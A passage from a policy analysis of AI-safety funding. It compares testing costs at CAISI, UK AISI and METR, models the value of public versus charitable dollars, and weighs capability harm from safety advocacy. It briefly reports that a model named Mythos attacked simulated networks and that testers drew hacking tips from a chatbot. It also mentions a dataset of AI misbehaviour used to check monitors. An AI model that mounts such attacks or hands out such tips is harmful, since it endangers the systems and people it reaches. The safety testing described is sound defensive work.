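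UK AISI warned that both simulations were easier than many real targets because nobody was defending the networks and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems, but they don't show that it could break into a well-protected bank. In May the institute retested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

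These tests use a lot of computing. UK AISI let Mythos process up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) in each simulated attack, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. The institute later warned that lower-budget tests can understate a model's abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A charity can run such tests if a developer supplies the computing for free. METR accepts this kind of help and lists the donated tokens in its description of its funding, but this makes it depend on the companies it assesses.

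### Cost per output

The budget per test differs widely among CAISI, UK AISI and METR. If CAISI's funding arrived evenly through each year, it had received roughly $34 million by May 2026. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, so each cost at most about $850,000. UK AISI had tested 30 models since 2023, and its 2025–26 budget alone comes to about $2.9 million per model. METR evaluated five models in three months of 2025, which comes to about $400,000 each at its 2024 rate of spending, although its spending had probably grown.

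CAISI counts evaluations and UK AISI counts models, and one model can have several evaluations. UK AISI's budget also pays for grants, research and Inspect, free software that other testers use. We therefore can't conclude that CAISI is more than three times as efficient as UK AISI. METR spent part of those three months on a trial of how AI affects programmers' productivity and on a dataset of AI misbehaviour, which UK AISI then used to check automated monitors. METR's accounts also leave out the free tokens.

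Cost per output is more useful when two bodies run nearly the same test on the same model. An analyst could then add up what each spent on staff time and computing, include the value of donated access, and check which result held up better. On cost alone, a cheap test that missed a dangerous ability would still look better than a more expensive one that found it. The analyst also can't tell from the cost whether an evaluation was new, or whether the developer had already found the problem.

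### Whether anyone acts on the results

UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times. One of its teams, led by Xander Davies, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Flaws are evidently not hard to find, but a test reduces risk only if it leads someone to fix the model, delay its release, restrict its use or protect the systems it could attack. Davies says that companies try to fix the problems his team reports and tell it what they have done. This is useful evidence that testing leads to fixes, but it comes from the testers, and the companies might have found some of the flaws themselves.

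Suppose a government institute and a charity each find ten serious flaws for the same money, and developers would have fixed one of the ten anyway. If developers fix six after hearing from the institute but only four after hearing from the charity, the institute has caused five extra fixes and the charity three, so r is about 1.7. If officials then stop the institute from sharing most of its findings, and developers fix only two, r falls to 0.33 even though the testers are just as skilled as before.

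Government safety work can prompt action without being published. CAISI can tell a developer privately about a flaw, and a classified report can help the National Security Agency protect government networks. But businesses can't use an unpublished report to choose a model, and outside researchers can't check it for mistakes. Senator Budd argued in his letter that CAISI's published work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American companies avoid unsafe models. In its Mythos report, UK AISI told organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems, but nobody has measured how many did.

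### The first dollars and the later ones

The first few million dollars given to a new institute may be worth far more than the next few million. They pay for a small team that understands the technology, negotiates access and can answer a minister's questions in an emergency. According to IFP, the US government didn't have enough of this capacity when Anthropic released Mythos to selected users. The White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and the federal cybersecurity agency still had no access to the model weeks later. Once a government has a capable team, more money mostly buys additional tests, some of which METR or another country's institute may already be running.

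If an institute's value grows with the square root of its budget (an illustrative assumption), raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $27 million adds 38 per cent as much value per dollar as the first $10 million did. A further rise to $84 million adds 22 per cent as much per dollar. An advocate who uses the institute's average value per dollar to justify the next increase would greatly overstate r.

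Returns might instead rise at first, because an institute needs lawyers, secure computers and a minimum number of specialists before it can do much. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to contribute meaningfully at a minimal scale, and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. If the lower estimate is right, the next $11 million could be worth more per dollar than the $15 million CAISI has now. But IFP is arguing for a larger budget, and it estimates the cost of the work, not its value. Its comparison of $84 million with the price of one F-35 fighter shows only that the government could afford the larger budget.

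IFP also expects that CAISI could run its tests for many years before they needed major updates, which would make later funding less urgent, but UK AISI's experience suggests that tests go out of date sooner. No model had finished The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's two simulations, before April 2026, and by mid-May a single model had completed both. If tests go out of date this quickly, an established institute has to keep building harder ones, so the value of later funding falls more slowly.

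### Estimating the relative value

No one appears to have published an estimate of r for AI safety. The closest is the guess that a senior government employee gave 80,000 Hours, which implies an r of about 0.5 for great government programmes. That is one person's opinion, and it wasn't about AI. GiveWell's benchmark for government spending concerns health and poverty, so it can't simply be applied to model testing.

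A survey could ask people who know both sectors how much extra money for METR would be as valuable as another $10 million for CAISI. The question has to specify the next $10 million, because respondents might otherwise judge the average value of CAISI's funding. It should also state whether CAISI could publish its results. Grantmakers may favour groups they already fund, and former officials may favour their old agencies, so the survey should report the two groups' answers separately.

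Funders' choices provide some evidence. Under the earlier assumptions, Open Philanthropy's grant to NSF's safety programme broke even only if the average dollar in the programme was worth at least about 0.29 philanthropic dollars. That is a minimum for q times r, so r would have to be higher if some projects were irrelevant. Philanthropic funds have also contributed to the Alignment Project, and UK AISI has funded METR, which suggests that each side sees value in the other's work. But a funder may contribute to build a relationship or influence the agenda, so a gift doesn't prove that the funder thinks r is above 1.

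Direct donations to CAISI's work would be better evidence. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a foundation through which private donors could support NIST's activities. If well-informed AI safety donors used it to fund CAISI's ordinary testing instead of funding METR's, they would show that they valued the next dollar at CAISI at least as highly as the next dollar at METR. Gifts for work that only CAISI could do would be weaker evidence of the value of the rest of its budget.

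r also rises if donors gain much more money than good charities can use, because an extra private dollar then becomes less valuable. METR can't use all of the new wealth in the field, because it protects its independence by refusing donations from employees of leading AI companies. Public money avoids that conflict of interest but brings political pressure.

A range of 0.2 to 1.5 for r seems reasonable, though it rests on judgement more than measurement. The lower end fits an agency that can't publish and has little influence on developers, while the upper end fits an institute with trusted staff, unusual access and results that companies act on. A campaign matches direct giving if r is about 0.2 under the favourable assumptions used earlier to illustrate the multiplier, or about 2.1 under the cautious ones.

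## When safety advocacy also enlarges spending on AI capabilities

Many advocates of AI safety fear that developers are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it. In their view, public money that speeds this up does harm, so any estimate of a campaign's benefit has to subtract the harm from such spending that the campaign helped bring about. The multiplier formula does this with capability harm (k).

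A campaign can cause capability harm by supporting a large AI budget that contains some safety money, or by warning about powerful AI so effectively that a government decides to build it. Safety research can itself make AI more capable, but that side effect comes from the safety money, so it lowers the relative value (r) and should be left out of k. If a dollar of research does 0.4 of good and its side effects do 0.1 of harm, r is 0.3.

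### The $32 billion package

In May 2024 Senators Schumer, Young, Heinrich and Rounds published an AI policy roadmap that urged Congress to reach "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). That was more than ten times what the government was spending. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) reported that Schumer expected a defence programme of about the same size on top.

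The senators took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a board led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). In 2021 the commission had proposed doubling funding for non-defence AI research every year, from about $1 billion to $32 billion in fiscal 2026, which would have been close to federal spending on biomedical research. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* justifies the increase by citing competition with China and a worry that a few companies were deciding which research got done. In 2024 Rounds also compared the proposed spending with China's, and told reporters that the money would "pay dividends to the taxpayers", according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024).

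Safety advocates had some opportunity to influence the roadmap. The senators held nine forums in 2023 with more than 150 experts from industry, universities and civil society (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). Three of the four senators also had Horizon fellows on their staff. But the figure was already three years old, and most of the priorities in Ambrose's summary are things that scientists and universities wanted anyway, such as computing for academics, better scientific data, new materials and repairs to NIST's buildings. The roadmap did recommend work on AI-enhanced biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, including tools for testing models. Brookings' *What to make of the new AI Roadmap* (2024) notes criticism that the roadmap favoured industry and protected people too little from AI's harms.

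Congress never provided the surge. The table compares the commission's path with the totals from NITRD.

| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Federal AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.12 billion spent |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $2.98 billion enacted |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.32 billion requested |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.82 billion requested |

*Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the government invested roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, but that figure matches the White House's request. According to CRS's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, Congress used a continuing resolution to hold research funding at the previous year's level, so the government probably invested closer to $3 billion.

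The roadmap therefore seems to have done little good or harm through the budget. It also wasn't responsible for the AI Safety Institute's first $10 million, which Biden had signed into law two months earlier in an ordinary spending bill, so safety funding can evidently pass without being part of a $32 billion package.

Some groups still ask for safety and capability money together. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gave the Trump administration proposals that included support for the AI Safety Institute, a full-scale version of the National AI Research Resource, and more AI and computing at the Department of Energy. A member of Congress who wants faster computers may accept the institute in a package that funds both, but the advocate then shares responsibility for the computers.

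### The break-even condition

Suppose a share s of a package is safety money that does b of good per dollar, and the rest does h of harm per dollar, measured in the same unit. The package helps only if

sb > (1 − s)h

If 5 per cent of the package is safety money, the package does more good than harm only if each safety dollar does more than 19 times as much good as each remaining dollar does harm. If the share is 20 per cent, the ratio has to be more than four.

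The earlier multiplier examples give two possible values for b. A dollar of the safety line, after subtracting the displaced value, was worth 0.15 in the cautious case and 0.75 in the favourable one. The table shows how much harm the other dollars can do before the package stops being worthwhile, assuming all the money is additional.

| Safety share (s) | Required good per safety dollar | Highest tolerable h if b is 0.15 | Highest tolerable h if b is 0.75 |
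|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | more than 19h | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| 20% | more than 4h | 0.038 | 0.188 |

In a $1 billion package with a 5 per cent share, for example, the $50 million of safety money does $7.5 million of good in the cautious case. The package does more good than harm only if the other $950 million does less than $7.5 million of harm, or about 0.8 cents per dollar. Both shares are realistic, since trustworthy AI usually received 10 to 15 per cent of NSF's AI grant money. A donor who counts only research on advanced general models might put the share at 2 per cent, in which case each safety dollar must do more than 49 times as much good as each other dollar does harm.

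This condition assumes that the advocates make every part of the package likelier by the same amount, which is often false. Suppose they raise the chance of the $50 million in safety money by 20 percentage points, but raise the chance of the other $950 million by only 1 point because it already had plenty of support. Their expected effect is $10 million more for safety and $9.5 million more for everything else. They then break even if a safety dollar does 0.95 times as much good as a dollar of the other spending does harm. If their endorsement had rescued the whole bill, a safety dollar would have to do 19 times as much good.

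Advocates therefore bear more responsibility for a bill's capabilities spending if they provide the deciding votes than if they add a safety clause to a bill that will pass anyway. For the roadmap, safety groups would probably have been doing the latter, because many other people wanted the $32 billion. But by the same reasoning, they deserve less credit for safety money that the sponsors had already decided to include.

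Safety and capabilities goals can also be mixed within a safety budget. The White House says its proposed increase for CAISI will help "accelerate AI innovation" and the global adoption of American AI, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $11 million of the $16 million is for evaluating AI systems' abilities, weaknesses and security threats. The other $5 million is for researching and publishing evaluations to promote "frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Most of this work is testing, so the direct harm is probably small, but advocates shouldn't assume that every dollar in the institute's budget slows AI development.

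### Warnings that make AI attractive

Warnings about AI can increase capability spending without any bargain. An advocate who persuades officials that AI could soon do the work of scientists or break into foreign networks may want them to be careful, but some officials will conclude that their country should have it first. The senators' roadmap contained both reactions. According to Ambrose, it recommended a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does information about nuclear weapons. It also proposed spending $32 billion a year to advance AI.

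The Genesis Mission is the largest recent American project to test this against. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to use AI in science. The Department of Energy is building a platform where agencies, laboratories and companies can use government data to develop scientific models. One aim is to train AI to plan and carry out research in robotic laboratories, according to *White House Orders AI for Science*.

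In July 2026 the government committed more than $5 billion to the mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes 18 challenges for more than 15 agencies. The challenges include finding the causes of chronic disease, planning the electricity grid, analysing old space data and designing parts for nuclear weapons. None is about making AI systems safe, although one aims to detect biological threats earlier.

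Much of the $5 billion may not be new money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). NSF's funding would fall from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion under the president's 2027 budget, which would reduce non-defence research by 10 per cent overall while providing $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*).

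AI had already been faring better than other research in the federal budget. NCSES's *Federal budget authority for R&D and R&D plant* puts all federal research at $199.3 billion in 2024 and $153.7 billion in the 2026 request, a fall of 23 per cent. NITRD's figure for AI fell by only about 5 per cent, from $2.98 billion in the 2024 budget to $2.82 billion in the 2026 request. Congress gave the main research agencies more than the White House requested for 2026, so the actual cuts were smaller, but the administration's request clearly favoured AI.

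It isn't clear whether safety advocates helped cause any of this. The White House's announcement gives faster discovery, better health and American leadership as reasons for the mission, but that is weak evidence that the advocates had no part, because a press release wouldn't usually credit people who had warned against the technology. The timing is somewhat better evidence. Schmidt's commission made the competitive case for AI research in 2021, before ChatGPT, and federal spending on AI research stayed at around $3 billion after experts took their warnings to the Senate in 2023. If those warnings had a large effect, spending would probably have risen sooner. However, Congress had capped total spending for two years, which could have hidden such an effect.

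A small effect would still matter. If safety warnings made the $5 billion one percentage point (an invented figure) more likely, they added an expected $50 million, about three times the increase that the White House wants for CAISI. Drexler's publicity for nanotechnology may have helped other people win money for research he didn't want, even if it wasn't the main cause. Interviews with the officials who designed the mission could show whether safety warnings influenced them. Until someone does those interviews, a donor can reasonably assume that the effect is small but shouldn't assume that it is zero.

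### Biodefence after 2001

American biodefence is an older case in which fear of a danger increased research that could itself be dangerous. In autumn 2001, anthrax sent through the post killed five people. The government responded by funding much more research on pathogens that terrorists might use, many of which scientists can safely handle only in high-containment laboratories. Biosafety level 3 laboratories are for microbes that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, and those at level 4, the highest, are for diseases that have no treatment.

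The number of such laboratories had been growing since the 1990s and kept rising after 2001. By 2008 there were 1,362 level 3 laboratories registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that no agency was responsible for biosafety in all of them. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) warns that an accidental or deliberate release could be disastrous. In a follow-up, GAO said the lack of national standards for designing and running the laboratories had increased the risk of accidents.

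Deliberate release was also a danger. In August 2008 the FBI alleged that a scientist employed at an Army biodefence laboratory to protect the country from anthrax had sent the anthrax letters that led to the expansion. He had died before he could be tried.

There was also a good case for the spending. An attack had just happened, and researchers can't develop and test a vaccine without handling the pathogen. Much of the work also helps against natural epidemics, which have killed far more people than bioterrorism. The recorded accidents were mostly less serious than critics had feared. Later testimony in GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* describes three safety incidents, none of which caused an infection, severe illness or death.

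That record doesn't settle whether the expansion did more good than harm, because the worst accidents would be rare. Suppose each of the 1,362 laboratories had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious release each year. The country would average one about every seven years, but would still have about a 26 per cent chance of going ten years without any. If the chance were 1 in a million, it would average one about every 700 years. Ten years without a serious release would therefore not be enough to tell reliably which risk the laboratories posed, even though one is a hundred times the other.

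The parallel with AI is imperfect, because an attack prompted most of the biodefence money, whereas AI safety advocates mostly warn of disasters that haven't happened. But the way the laboratories spread is relevant. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that GAO found the growth followed each agency's mission and the money available, without any government-wide strategy. An advocate who asks a government to take a danger seriously could also ask for a single body to oversee the resulting research, because such a body is much harder to create once dozens of agencies and universities have their own laboratories.

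### Safety research that tracks capability

Biodefence research is dual-use, meaning the same work can protect people or harm them. Some AI safety research has a similar problem. Training a model to follow its users' wishes can stop it from giving harmful answers but also makes the model a better product. A more reliable AI agent causes fewer accidents and can do more work unsupervised.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for signs of this overlap in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse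 on safety.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
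| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half the benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. QuALITY and ETHICS correlated more strongly with capability than the capability tests did with one another, which averaged about 0.68.

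The study compared finished models and didn't measure what any research project had changed, so it doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable. The correlations more directly show that companies will raise some safety scores just by building better models. Public money spent on raising those scores may therefore buy little extra safety, even if it does no harm. Ren and colleagues also point out that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. This is a particular danger for a government programme whose reviewers come from general computing.

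The result can also depend on how a test is scored. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four newer benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The models' accuracy on safe and unsafe records together correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a standard knowledge test, but their accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation was 0.85 among the first nine models tested, so estimates from a handful of models can be badly wrong. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

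The negative correlations are the most useful for a funder because they identify problems that tend to get worse as models improve, so waiting for better models won't solve them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores in tests of biological risk. A public programme could favour such problems and require applicants to report how their method changes both safety and capability scores on the same model. The exclusion rule in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme was a rougher attempt at this.

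### Why the harm may be small

Public spending on AI research is tiny compared with what companies spend. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The federal government spends roughly $3 billion on AI research, which is 0.4 per cent of that amount, and the Genesis commitment is 0.7 per cent.

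A small package can do only limited harm, but it also contains little safety money, so its size alone doesn't make it worthwhile. The better argument compares the good done by the next safety dollar with the harm done by the next capability dollar. If 5 per cent of a package goes to safety, that good must be more than 19 times that harm for the package to do net good. Suppose the world spends $0.5 billion on safety and $725 billion on capabilities, and that doubling safety spending would cancel the harm from doubling capability spending. The next safety dollar would then do 1,450 times as much good as the next capability dollar does harm. The ratio would still be 145 if doubling safety spending cancelled only a tenth of that harm, but if it cancelled a hundredth, the ratio would be 14.5 and the package would do net harm.

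These assumptions are very rough. Most of the $725 billion is for data centres and equipment, so a public dollar spent on new ideas could advance AI more than an average company dollar does. CSIS argues that public research encourages companies to spend more by creating knowledge that private research builds on. CSIS offers this as a reason to increase the budget, but for someone worried about capabilities it is a reason to raise h. The comparison would also have looked different if Congress had followed the roadmap, since $32 billion a year is more than OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

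Much public AI research is applied science. Using AI to study childhood cancer or predict when bridges need repair probably does little to bring about dangerous systems, and the direct benefits could be large. Suppose a package is 5 per cent safety research, 75 per cent harmless applied science and 20 per cent capability research. For the package to break even, a safety dollar has to do only four times as much good as a capability dollar does harm, the same ratio as in a package of 20 per cent safety and 80 per cent capability research. For anyone who values cancer research for its own sake, its benefits could make the package worthwhile even without any safety money.

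But some of the spending is less harmless. According to NITRD, about 60 per cent of the 2024 total was for research mainly about AI itself. NITRD's supplement for 2026 lists learning, planning and reasoning among the abilities that agencies should advance, and gives American "global dominance in AI" as an aim. Genesis's robotic laboratories are meant for applied science, but an AI system that can plan chemistry experiments might also help to plan AI experiments.

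Public research can also train experts who don't depend on AI companies. Governments need these experts to check developers' claims about their own systems, and universities need computing power to study advanced models. NSF has run a pilot programme since 2024 that gives academics computing power and data, according to the House Science Committee (2026). CSIS adds that public money can support research on interpretability and privacy, which offers any one company little short-term return.

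This benefit depends on where the experts work. NSCAI cites a study that found 131 AI professors had left American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, and another 90 had joined companies but kept part-time university posts. If graduates of a public programme mostly follow them into industry, the programme will have trained staff for the companies it was supposed to check. But if enough graduates stay in universities or join a body like CAISI, even a budget labelled as capability research could make AI somewhat safer.
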